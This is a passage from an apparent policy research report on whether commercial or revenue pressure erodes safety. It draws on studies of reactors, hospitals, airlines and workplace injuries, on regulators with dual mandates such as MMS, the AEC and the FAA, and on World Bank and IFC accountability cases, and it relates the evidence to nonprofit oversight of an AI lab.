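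The claim that safety improved has weaker support than the claim that it didn't get worse. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in data and method and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. Without the years 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Even Lei and Tsai found no evidence that the new owners ran the reactors less safely. But emergency shutdowns are rare enough that both analyses could have missed a modest decline in safety.

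Studies of hospitals that became for-profit bear most directly on a nonprofit's conversion. HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014) reports that Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 converting hospitals with 631 similar hospitals that did not convert. Profit margins improved at the converting hospitals, but the study found no difference in the quality of care or in deaths among Medicare patients. AJMC's *Financial, Clinical Outcomes for Hospitals Converting to For-Profit Status* (2014) reports that the converting hospitals did not take fewer poor or minority patients either. In the Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014), Jha called a focus on for-profit or nonprofit status "a distraction".

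This is evidence against the idea that conversion must harm the public, but Jha's conclusion goes further than the evidence. Most of the converting hospitals were small or medium-sized. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* points out that studies of conversions in the 1990s generally found that deaths increased. In the nursing homes, Gupta and colleagues found more than five times as much harm once they accounted for changes in the patients. If converted hospitals also attracted healthier patients and their records didn't capture the difference, a comparison with similar hospitals could miss an increase in deaths.

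### Profit targets and thin margins

Analysts' profit forecasts can put a company under pressure even without a change of ownership. When eBay missed analysts' forecast by one cent per share in the last quarter of 2004, its share price fell 22 percent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). A manager who expects to miss a forecast by a cent can close the gap by making people work faster or putting off training.

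Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined injury records that American workplaces had reported to the federal safety agency. Companies that exactly met or barely beat an earnings forecast had injury rates roughly 12 percent higher than companies that missed it or beat it comfortably, according to ISHN's *Study* (2017). Employees at the companies that met or barely beat the forecast had heavier workloads, and those companies had made unusual cuts in spending that managers could postpone. The comparison can't prove that the forecast caused the injuries, because companies that barely meet one may differ from others in several ways. But a busy year alone would not explain the pattern, because busy companies should often beat their forecasts comfortably, and companies that did so had lower injury rates.

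Airline accidents may follow a similar pattern. A study by Madsen of Brigham Young University covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target, and each 10 percent deviation in either direction was associated with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. An airline far below its target can't reach it by skimping on maintenance, and one far above has no need to.

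The researchers disagree about whether managers knowingly compromise safety to meet financial targets. Ozel says in *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations* (2017) that managers "might decide to risk injuries" for the sake of investors, but Madsen doubts that anyone makes this trade consciously. If Madsen is right, asking managers whether they put safety first would reveal very little, because they could sincerely say yes.

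An earlier study, *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990), found instead that airlines had fewer accidents after more profitable years. Rose used data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and adjusted for average flight length, the airline's experience, operations abroad and in Alaska, and whatever affected all airlines in a given year. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample, was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures.

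Rose compared each airline with its own average to check whether well-run airlines are simply good at both safety and profits. The link between profit and safety got stronger, and an airline had more accidents after its less profitable years. The effect seemed to come from smaller airlines, where the same difference in margin went with roughly 16 to 21 percent fewer accidents. She found no clear effect among the largest airlines, and suggests that they may have easier access to money or that federal inspectors may watch them more closely.

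Rose and Madsen can't both be fully right about airlines with very poor results, unless something changed between the periods they studied. Rose's model allows accidents only to rise or fall steadily with profit, so it could not have detected a peak near the target. A shortage of money and the temptation to divert it from safety may also be separate problems. An airline that can't afford new parts has too little money for safety, whatever its managers want. A company one cent short of a forecast has the money but also has a reason to spend it elsewhere.

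### Nonprofit hospitals after the crash of 2008

For a safety mandate under nonprofit control, the most relevant question is what a nonprofit gives up when it becomes poorer. *How do nonprofits respond to negative wealth shocks?* (Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody, 2017) examines this in American nonprofit hospitals, many of which own large investment portfolios and lost part of them in the 2008 stock market crash. The crash is a useful test because a hospital's losses on its shares had little to do with how well it treated patients.

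The average hospital did not raise its prices, although hospitals with few competitors did. Dranove and colleagues found no evidence that hospitals spent less on treating their patients. Instead, hospitals closed unprofitable services and kept the profitable ones. Healthcare Economist's *Do hospitals cost shift* (2013), which quotes an earlier draft of the study, lists trauma centers and alcohol and drug treatment among the services that hospitals cut back. Hospitals also spent less on advanced medical records systems but did not cut staff.

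So even nonprofit hospitals, which have no shareholders, closed services that lost money, including many that a community needs most. They may have had no good alternative, since a hospital that runs out of money can't treat anyone. Admitted patients got the same care as before, but a person injured in a car accident two years later might have had to travel farther to a trauma center. If that person died, the death would not appear in the hospitals' own statistics. Had Dranove and colleagues looked only at the care of admitted patients, they would have concluded that the market crash had not affected the hospitals' mission.

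In *Can Nonprofits Save Lives Under Financial Stress?*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how admitted patients fared after shocks that reduced how much a hospital could borrow. Deaths increased more at for-profit hospitals than at nonprofit ones, where the researchers found no significant increase. Differences between the patients did not explain the gap. At for-profit hospitals, patients with public insurance or high-risk diagnoses suffered most.

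This may also help explain why Joynt, Orav and Jha found no apparent harm from conversion. They studied hospitals whose profits were improving, where owners may have had enough money to avoid choosing between patients and returns. Gao and colleagues studied hospitals that did have to choose. If so, a nonprofit's control matters mainly when an institution cannot serve both, and years of good results under either form of ownership are weak evidence of how much that control matters. For the OpenAI Foundation, the comparison is encouraging about the safety of existing customers, but less encouraging about work that benefits people who will never be customers.

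### Does safety hold where accidents cost the owner money?

The contrast between reactors and nursing homes suggests that safety may hold up when an accident also stops the owner's revenue, but decline when the harm is hard to see or falls on other people. This explanation fits those two cases well, but the other studies support it unevenly.

| Study | Who bears the harm | What the harm costs the owner | What happened | Does it fit? |
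|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausman, sold reactors | Workers and neighbors | A lot for a shutdown | Safety no worse, perhaps better | Yes, for ordinary accidents |
| Gupta and colleagues, nursing homes | Patients | Little | Deaths up 11% | Yes |
| Dranove and colleagues, poorer nonprofit hospitals | People who need the closed services | Nothing; closing them saves money | Unprofitable services cut | Yes |
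| Cohn and colleagues, buyouts of listed companies | Workers | Some | Injuries down 11–15% | Loosely |
| Caskey and Ozel, companies near a forecast | Workers | Some, often after the quarter ends | Injuries about 12% higher | In part |
| Gilje and Wittry, mines under listed owners | Miners | Some | Safety worse | No |
| Rose, airlines after lean years | Passengers and crew | A great deal | More accidents, mainly at small airlines | No |
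| Gao and colleagues, hospitals that could borrow less | Patients | Probably similar under both forms of ownership | Deaths up more at for-profits | Doesn't explain the gap |
| HealthDay, on converted hospitals | Patients | Unclear | No change in deaths | Unclear |
| Khan, health workers on a bonus | Families | Nothing to the worker | Unpaid care per visit unchanged | No, though the bonus was tiny |

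Caskey and Ozel provide the best single test, because they compared employers for whom the same injury had different costs. American companies pay premiums for workers' compensation insurance, and some premiums depend more than others on a company's own claims. The gap in injuries was wider where premiums responded less to claims, and also at companies with less union presence, where fewer people may be able to object. The cost of an injury does seem to affect how much safety managers will sacrifice to meet a forecast. But a higher cost didn't eliminate the problem, perhaps because premiums rise later, while a missed forecast hurts the company this quarter.

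Airlines are the hardest case for the hypothesis because a crash can ruin an airline, yet small airlines still had more accidents after financially bad years. An airline that is short of cash may be unable to buy safety improvements that would pay for themselves, and one close to bankruptcy has little left to lose in a crash. The hypothesis therefore holds only if an accident would soon cost the owner money and the owner has both cash to spend and a business worth protecting. Hausman's warning about plants close to closure is consistent with this.

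That version fits the evidence better, but partly because someone who already knew the results could choose the conditions to match. Strict inspection would also explain several of the findings, since regulators can close a reactor and may watch large airlines most closely. The two explanations can't be separated at reactors, because it is the regulator that turns an unsafe condition into lost revenue. Neither explanation easily fits the hospitals that could borrow less, where deaths increased at one type of hospital but not significantly at the other. Something about nonprofit ownership seems to have protected patients there, even if it didn't protect trauma centers.

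The hypothesis would predict that a single AI lab handles problems differently depending on whether customers notice them. A purely commercial lab would fix a chatbot that insults customers or goes offline, because the lab would lose sales within days. But no customer would notice if the lab had skipped two weeks of testing whether the chatbot helps people make biological weapons.

### From small harms to catastrophes

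All these researchers studied harms common enough to count, because disasters are so rare that a few decades without one don't show whether an owner is careful. Hausman therefore used smaller events and assumed that their frequency rises and falls with the risk of disaster.

Rose had some evidence for such a link. She counted fatal and nonfatal accidents together because she assumed that the same failures cause both and that chance determines whether an accident is fatal. When she looked at fatal accidents alone, low profits still predicted more of them, though the estimate was less precise.

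Rose's data also show that incident reports can be a misleading measure of safety. She studied both accidents, which involve death, serious injury or major damage to the aircraft, and "incidents", which are hazards that ended without such harm. Airlines reported about 87 incidents per million departures, compared with three accidents. Foreign flights had a 35 percent higher risk of accidents than comparable domestic flights, but only 1 to 5 percent of the reported incidents expected on domestic flights. Rose thinks this is at least partly because some incidents went unreported, which is harder to detect abroad. Incident reports would therefore make the more dangerous foreign flights look much safer than domestic ones. They can also make a careful airline look worse than a careless one, because the careful airline reports more of its own mistakes.

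Even accurate incident counts can mislead if small accidents and disasters need different precautions. Suppose a reactor owner can spend $4 million a year on maintenance that prevents two shutdowns, each costing $5 million. The owner will pay for that maintenance. The owner could also build a $50 million flood wall that cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Over 40 years, the wall would prevent $360 million of expected harm. But if the owner can lose at most $5 billion, the wall reduces the owner's expected losses by only $18 million, and a purely commercial owner won't build it. The plant would then have fewer shutdowns but the same risk of a flood disaster.

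The economist Anthony Heyes writes that the US Price-Anderson Act has largely removed reactor operators' liability for accident damage outside the plant. Hausman argues that limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, and that strict regulation is always necessary.

A poor record on small harms should worry an observer more than a good record should reassure one. A company that lets injuries rise to meet a quarterly forecast has shown that it will give up some safety for money, even when its own employees are hurt and the government counts the injuries. It has less reason to protect strangers from an accident that may never happen. A company with few injuries may have prevented them only to protect its revenue.

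The size of the effects is harder to apply to catastrophic risks. Most of the changes in these studies are increases or decreases of about a tenth. If commercial pressure raised a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe by a tenth, the risk would become 0.55 percent, a difference that would matter much less than an error in the original estimate. But these studies cover settings where inspectors, insurers or courts respond to frequent accidents. Without that response, the effect could be much larger.

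Spending on precautions against disasters, such as the reactor's flood wall and backup generators, would be more direct evidence, because it changes long before the number of disasters does. Rose would have preferred to study airlines' safety spending, but she could not get adequate data.

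## Case histories of public agencies that earned revenue and policed safety

A public agency's budget and staffing are on record, and a disaster usually leads to an official inquiry into both. Three American agencies had to help an industry grow while protecting the public from it. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) collected royalties on offshore oil and inspected the rigs. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) promoted flying and certified aircraft. MMS most resembles an institution that must earn returns. The other two had a duty to promote an industry, which can create similar pressure without a revenue target.

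### Offshore oil

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 to lease the seabed, collect royalties, approve drilling plans and enforce safety rules. In fiscal 2008, MMS paid out a record $23.4 billion in income from onshore and offshore energy leases. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed after the 2010 disaster, reported that the industry paid about $10 million a year in inspection fees, or 3 percent of the budget of MMS's immediate successor. That implies a budget of roughly $330 million, or about $1 for every $70 that MMS paid out in fiscal 2008.

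Congress almost scrapped the Minerals Management Service (MMS) a little over a decade after its creation, according to a Cato Institute review of Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017), a study of regulators with several duties. The agency's leaders wanted a larger role in raising revenue, which would help secure its future. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on some deepwater oil to encourage drilling, and in 2001 President Bush ordered agencies to speed up energy projects. Producing deepwater wells in the Gulf of Mexico grew from 65 in 1985 to more than 600 in 2009, while MMS went from 55 inspectors in 1985 to 58 about twenty years later.

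The engineers who reviewed permits were overloaded too. According to the Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010), applications to modify permits in the New Orleans district rose 71 percent, from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009. Engineers on call at night couldn't open the permit database from home. Some engineers said companies would phone one district office after another until somebody approved their request.

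Under several administrations, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) tried to make companies adopt a documented safety management system. The industry objected, and MMS's successor did not issue the requirement until September 2010, five months after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. MMS also proposed to collect more data on accidents, but dropped the plan when the White House budget office agreed with companies that it would cost too much. Companies therefore had no legal duty to report near misses. The National Commission found that American offshore drilling had the highest reported death rate among its international peers but the lowest reporting of injuries, which suggests that many injuries went unreported.

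On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out and the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster listed nine decisions that had increased the risk. Each had a safer alternative, and at least seven saved time. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had approved one of them, a plan to set a cement plug 3,000 feet below the sea floor. The commission's chairmen told Congress that no regulation had specified basic procedures for the pressure test that the crew misread (Graham and Reilly, 2011, *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*).

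The commission blamed the companies for the immediate errors, but it also blamed the way the government had designed MMS. "From birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling," it wrote, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. In its view, political demand for lease revenue and industry demand for quick permits had pushed safety aside over many years.

But MMS neglected revenue as well. In the late 1990s, some of its leases omitted a clause that would have restored royalties when oil prices rose, a drafting mistake that the commission complained was costing the country tens of billions of dollars. The industry also blocked new rules for valuing royalties. MMS therefore seems to have given way to the industry on both revenue and safety, rather than simply putting revenue first.

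### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage private companies to develop nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. These duties conflicted within two years, when a group of utilities wanted to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's panel of safety experts wrote that it couldn't yet be confident the reactor would be safe there. The commissioners issued a construction permit anyway, reasoning that the group could settle the open questions before the reactor ran, and kept the panel's letter from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the panel to publish its reports. In 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

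Utilities then ordered reactors much faster than the AEC hired people to check them. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent, according to the official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's safety work.

The side of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that developed reactors also controlled the money for safety research. In the late 1960s it favored work on a new type of reactor over tests of the ordinary ones that utilities were buying. Small experiments in Idaho in 1970 and 1971 suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheated core. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the AEC's own scientists expressed doubts about cooling rules that the agency was defending.

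The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), giving safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to another agency. Distrust of the AEC was one reason for the split. After the oil embargo of 1973, the government also wanted an agency devoted to new energy supplies.

### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required the Federal Aviation Agency, the FAA's predecessor, to both promote civil aviation and keep it safe. After Congress let airlines set their own fares and routes in 1978, new carriers multiplied, while the number of FAA inspectors fell in the early 1980s. ValuJet, a carrier that started later, grew from 2 aircraft to about 50 in under three years. In February 1996, FAA staff suggested in a memo that the agency consider making ValuJet qualify for its certificate again. The FAA had not done so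 by May 11, when a fire in the cargo hold brought down a ValuJet plane in Florida and killed all 110 people aboard.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, put part of the blame on the FAA. After a cargo fire in 1988, the board had urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in such holds, and the FAA had decided that they would cost more than they were worth. The FAA had to choose between safety and cost, and it chose the cheaper option. This doesn't prove that its duty to promote aviation was responsible, because American regulators with no such duty also must weigh costs against benefits.

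Congress changed the law that autumn, in a section titled "Elimination of dual mandate." The new wording made safety the highest priority, but the law still directs the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The legislators who settled the final text said they wanted to address a public perception that promotion might conflict with safety, not to change the FAA's organization or functions.

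### Agencies that never became famous

These histories are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often agencies with two duties fail. If most safety regulators had a second duty, most disasters would happen under them even if the second duty did no harm.

Disasters also happen under agencies whose only duty is safety. Congress moved mine safety out of the Interior Department in 1977, partly because that department also promoted mining. On April 5, 2010, fifteen days before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, a blast at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. An internal review later found serious failures in the Mine Safety and Health Administration's inspections.

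Carrigan compared agencies across the federal government, using the scores that the Bush administration gave to nearly every federal program between 2002 and 2008. This reduced the bias that comes from picking famous failures. According to the Cato Institute's review, his data covered 144 agencies and 1,062 programs. Regulators that also did other kinds of work scored on average 32 percent lower than those that only regulated, and 17 percent lower than agencies that did not regulate.

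This supports the prediction that agencies with one clear mission perform better. But the scores measured how well the executive branch thought its own programs worked, not how many people those programs protected. Programs also scored higher for having a clear purpose and measurable results, both of which an agency with two conflicting duties would find harder to demonstrate, however good its inspectors were. Congress may also give several duties to agencies whose work is already unusually difficult.

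Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, predicts, as the multitask model does, that agencies will "systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure" when those goals conflict with more measurable ones (quoted in Government Executive's *When Goals Collide*, 2008). MMS could count leases, permits and barrels of oil every month, but years could pass without a major blowout whether its oversight was good or bad. Biber's argument may also explain the lost royalties, since Congress could see how many leases MMS sold more easily than how much money was missing from them.

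Carrigan accepts that agencies with several duties tend to perform worse, but he doubts that this alone explains the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) already kept revenue collection and offshore regulation in separate divisions, so different staff counted royalties and approved cement plugs. He puts considerable weight on political pressure. Congress wanted more domestic oil, and politicians from both branches generally praised MMS until the well blew out. A regulator that collected no royalties would have faced many of the same demands.

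Both explanations could be partly right. Revenue may have given Congress a reason to want more drilling even if it never influenced an inspector directly, much as shares in AI companies might influence a government that also regulated them. If revenue had its effect mainly through Congress, moving the royalty collectors to another office would have done little to reduce the pressure for more drilling.

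### Whether splitting the agencies worked

The nuclear split has lasted for more than fifty years, but it did not immediately change how regulators behaved. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

In 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost through part of the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money, though the NRC's chairman rejected that finding. If the inspector general was right, the NRC accepted more risk to protect a company's returns even though it had no duty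 to promote nuclear power.

The split probably still had some value. Safety held up at the reactors Hausman studied partly because a regulator could close them, and that threat might have been less believable from a regulator that also had to promote nuclear power. In 2024 Congress moved partway back toward mixed duties by telling the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

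The FAA's record tests whether rewording an agency's mission works without reorganizing the agency. In 2007 an FAA supervisor let Southwest Airlines keep flying 46 jets that had missed required inspections for cracks. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life if left unfixed. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second crash less than five months later brought the total deaths to 346. Yet US passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. The FAA deserves some of the credit for that, but the airlines' fear of losing passengers also contributed.

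According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), Interior Secretary Ken Salazar justified splitting MMS by citing its conflicting missions. He ordered the split within a month of the explosion. By October 2011, one bureau sold leases, another enforced safety, and a separate office collected the revenue. Funding was also changing, so any improvement might have come from the money rather than the split. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) reports that the administration asked for another $100 million and that the agency's director hoped to add 200 inspectors.

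It is also hard to tell whether oversight improved. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau's own later restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses. No spill like Macondo occurred in the nearly 15 years that the safety bureau existed, but only one occurred in MMS's 28 years. At that rate, the chance of 15 years without another would have been almost 60 percent even if the split had changed nothing.

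The leasing and safety bureaus still answered to the same assistant secretary and, through that official, to presidents with their own drilling policies. The safety bureau tightened its rules on well control in 2016, under Obama, and loosened them in 2019, under Trump, although its mission had not changed. The National Commission had warned that Salazar's plan would not fully protect safety from pressure to increase production and revenue. It wanted Congress to establish an independent safety agency by law, funded by industry fees and led by a director serving a fixed term of five or six years, but Congress never did so.

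A secretary's order had created the split, so a later secretary could reverse it. On July 10, 2026, Doug Burgum merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. In the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, he argued that reviews had traced the disaster primarily to companies' operational failures and not to MMS's organization. This matches the commission's account of the immediate causes but omits its conclusion that mixed duties had weakened the agency. The order keeps revenue collection separate and existing safety rules in force. Burgum also promised savings on duplicate management and presented the merger as a way to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities.

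Former investigators have warned that the merger could weaken oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Senior Democrats asked the GAO to examine the merger (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). By late August the new agency's acting director was preparing to leave for Halliburton, one of the three companies the commission blamed for Macondo (Patteson, 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). A regulator who might want such a job has a reason not to antagonize the industry, though the move doesn't show that the acting director favored it while in office.

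The order requires the new agency's director to report on its safety and inspection program within a year. In 2025 the government inspected offshore oil and gas structures about 11,980 times. If that number stays flat or falls while drilling expands, the new agency will be repeating what happened at MMS between 1985 and 2009. A higher number would be only mildly reassuring, because inspectors can raise the count by shortening each visit.

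## Evaluation records of development banks and microfinance lenders

A development bank earns most of its money the way an ordinary bank does. The World Bank's main lending arm holds capital from its member governments, borrows cheaply on the bond market, and lends to poorer countries at a slightly higher rate. Its public goal is to reduce poverty. But a government usually repays its loan out of taxes even if the project fails, so the failure rarely costs the bank much.

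The staff also have a reason to keep lending. A loan officer can get a loan approved within a year or two, and its size is easy to see. It may take ten years to find out whether the loan made anyone less poor, and by then the officer has another job. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that staff will concentrate on approvals if approvals get them promoted, even without bonuses.

### The World Bank's "approval culture"

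In February 1992 Lewis Preston, the World Bank's new president, asked a task force led by a vice president, Willi Wapenhans, to find out how well the Bank's projects were going. The share of ongoing projects with major problems had risen from 11 percent in fiscal 1981 to 20 percent in fiscal 1991, according to the Independent Evaluation Group's *How the Wapenhans report came to change the World Bank*. Evaluators had rated as unsatisfactory 15 percent of the completed projects they reviewed in fiscal 1981 and 37.5 percent of those they reviewed in fiscal 1991.

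Staff reported on the ongoing projects they ran, while a separate evaluation department reviewed completed ones. The 20 percent and the 37.5 percent therefore cover different projects and aren't strictly comparable. Still, one would expect such a gap if staff were reluctant to report that their own projects were failing.

Wapenhans blamed an "approval culture". Multinational Monitor (1994) quotes him as saying that staff had a "systematic and growing bias" toward optimistic forecasts when they appraised a project. He complained in his covering memo, held in the World Bank's *Portfolio Management Task Force* archive, that the Bank's record was "measured in commitments and not in developmental achievements". Each project got an average of 12 staff weeks of supervision a year, only four of them in the field. The head of the East Asia region added that staff had once spent two-thirds of their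 time on a project after appraising it, but now spent less than half.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the failures. In a paper on "pressure to lend", the World Bank found that unsatisfactory projects had taken about 12 percent longer than satisfactory ones and used 18 percent more staff time. Difficult projects probably take longer and fail more often. The finding is still consistent with Wapenhans's complaint about optimism, since staff can spend many months making a bad project look good.

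It is less clear that the World Bank was putting money ahead of its mission. Lending volume isn't profit, and Preston wrote that the emphasis on lending also came from the Bank's executive directors, its borrowers and the international community. Many of them saw more lending as the mission itself. The episode is better evidence that institutions neglect goals that are hard to measure than that they neglect unprofitable ones.

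The World Bank's portfolio looked somewhat better in fiscal 1992, but the Bank attributed this largely to managers restructuring, canceling or closing bad projects. This was useful, but it didn't show that new loans were any better. The Bank later began rating how well staff prepared and supervised each project, and it still uses those ratings.

### Profit and development at the IFC

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's arm for private investment, lends to companies and buys shares in them without a government guarantee, so it can lose more when a project fails than a lender that has such a guarantee.

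Cole, Melecky and colleagues (2020), in *Long-run Returns to Private Equity in Emerging Markets*, used the cash flows from every equity investment the IFC made in 130 countries over 58 years. They found that, at least from 1961 until 2010, risk-adjusted returns were comparable to those of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to the NBER's *The Return to Impact Investing in Developing Countries*, an investor earning the IFC's returns from 1961 to 2019 would have had 15 percent more wealth at the end than one who bought the index. The difference is about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

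The IFC's record shows that an investor with a public mission can earn a normal return for decades, though the IFC may have advantages that others lack. Cole and colleagues measured its returns, not how much its investments helped anyone. If private investors would have funded the same companies, the IFC earned its money without adding much. There is some evidence against this. Returns fell as countries' banking systems grew and as they relaxed controls on foreign capital, which suggests that the IFC had done well by investing where capital was scarce. It also suggests that the IFC's financial and public goals become harder to combine as a country develops. The IFC can then move to riskier places, accept less profit, or stay and compete for deals that private investors would fund anyway.

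The IFC's internal evaluators rate projects both on development and on the IFC's own return. Their reviews in the 2000s found that most projects did well on both or badly on both. The ratings agree partly because the development rating includes whether the business succeeded, so a bankrupt factory scores badly on both even if it helped its neighbors.

Even without that overlap, the correlation would be weak evidence of what the IFC does when earning returns conflicts with protecting people. Profitable projects could be better for development on average even if the IFC refused to spend money on people they had harmed. Complaints from those people are better evidence, because they show what the IFC did when helping was against its own or its client's interests.

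### The power plant at Mundra

In 2008 the IFC lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant near the port of Mundra in Gujarat, India. About 400 million Indians had no electricity at the time. Fishing families lived on the shore for eight or nine months a year, close to the channels that would carry the plant's cooling water. In June 2011 their association complained that the project was harming fish stocks, polluting the air and blocking access to the shore.

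The complaint went to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), the IFC's independent complaints office. CAO now reports directly to the IFC's board. It can investigate, recommend a remedy and check whether the IFC provides one, but it can't order the IFC to pay.

CAO completed its audit in August 2013, five months after the plant reached full operation. It credited the IFC with much diligent work but found that, before lending, the IFC had not matched its checks to the risks or adequately considered vulnerable communities. The IFC responded with an action plan consisting mostly of studies. CAO judged the response insufficient in 2015 and again in 2017. In September 2018 the company repaid the loan early, and the IFC took no further action.

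CAO's *Third Monitoring Report* (2025) concluded that the IFC had carried out most of the studies it promised without resolving the families' complaints. When CAO visited in March 2025, people still reported smaller catches, salty drinking water and ash on their drying fish. CAO thought most of the problems probably came from the whole industrial zone, which includes another large coal plant and one of India's largest private ports. But it considered the IFC-financed plant a likely cause of some, including severe erosion near the cooling-water outlet. A system that reuses the cooling water would significantly reduce the damage, but nobody had installed one. According to CAO's *India*, CAO closed the case in October 2025, more than 14 years after the complaint.

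The families also sued the IFC in the United States, where it claimed near-total immunity as an international organization. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, the Supreme Court ruled 7–1 in February 2019 that such organizations have only the immunity that foreign governments have (Kim, *The Supreme Court Rules in Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, 2019). Foreign governments can be sued over some commercial activities, so the case went back to the lower courts. In 2021 an appeals court found the IFC immune after all, because the case was essentially about harm from a plant in India (Jones Day, *D.C. Circuit Holds International Finance Corporation Immune From Suit*, 2021). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in April 2022, and no court ever decided whether the IFC had been careless (SCOTUSblog, *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*).

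CAO finished a draft of its third report in early 2019 but held it back because publication would have coincided with the lawsuit. The Centre for Financial Accountability (2025), which campaigned for the families, accuses CAO of concealing crucial evidence from the Supreme Court. Publishing the report probably wouldn't have changed the result, since the courts were deciding on immunity and CAO had already published two critical reports. But the lawsuit doesn't explain why CAO waited another three years after the case ended.

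### Child abuse at Bridge schools

In 2013 and 2016 the IFC invested $13.5 million in the owner of Bridge International Academies, a chain of low-cost private schools. CAO visited Kenya in February 2020 over a different complaint about the schools. During the visit, people in Nairobi told its staff of 15 survivors of sexual abuse by two Bridge teachers. CAO's head opened a case that September without waiting for a survivor to file a complaint.

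CAO published its investigation report in October 2023. According to CAO's *Second Compliance Monitoring Report* (2026), the investigation found that the IFC had not considered the risk of child sexual abuse when it invested, and that it had known of 23 incidents over the life of the investment. All but one took place while the IFC was responsible for supervising the project. The IFC had already sold its direct stake in March 2022, before the findings were published.

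The IFC's board approved an action plan in March 2024. Inclusive Development International, which supports the survivors, says in *Kenya* that this was the first such plan to commit the IFC to paying for a remedy directly, but objects that it offers no financial compensation for the abuse. The IFC instead designed a three-year, $12 million program of medical care, counseling, legal help and prevention across parts of Kenya. It expected the program to start in May 2026, but it had not started when CAO reported that July, more than six years after CAO's visit to Nairobi.

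Four former students who had complained in 2023 began to receive separate help in 2025. CAO rated this help "not effective". They reached a different counselor each time they called until their representatives objected. Two had to write business plans without adequate guidance. Three attended a one-day financial course and then received grants of about $309 each. The fourth, who had left school to support her family, couldn't attend the course because her job gave her no days off, and she received no grant.

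The IFC's board hired the law firm Freshfields to find out whether the IFC had obstructed the investigation. According to CAO (2025), Freshfields concluded that the IFC had not meant to obstruct it but could have cooperated faster and more rigorously. The World Bank Group published only a brief summary, and campaigners were still asking for the full report when Devex's *Pressure mounts on IFC to release report on Bridge sexual abuse case* appeared.

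Inattention seems a more likely explanation for the original failure than saving money, because the investment was tiny by the IFC's standards and asking a school company how it protects children costs very little. But the cost of a remedy, and the precedent it would set, probably do help to explain why survivors have received so little. The IFC and its sister agency MIGA, which insures investors, prefer training and community projects to compensation. In their *IFC/MIGA Interim Approach to Remedial Action* (2025), they argue that paying compensation could weaken their finances, expose them to lawsuits and give clients less reason to pay for harm themselves.

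The last argument has some merit, since a company might take fewer precautions if it expected the IFC to pay for its mistakes. But it is a weak reason to leave people without compensation when the company doesn't pay, especially if the IFC's own checks were at fault.

### What the complaints office could and couldn't do

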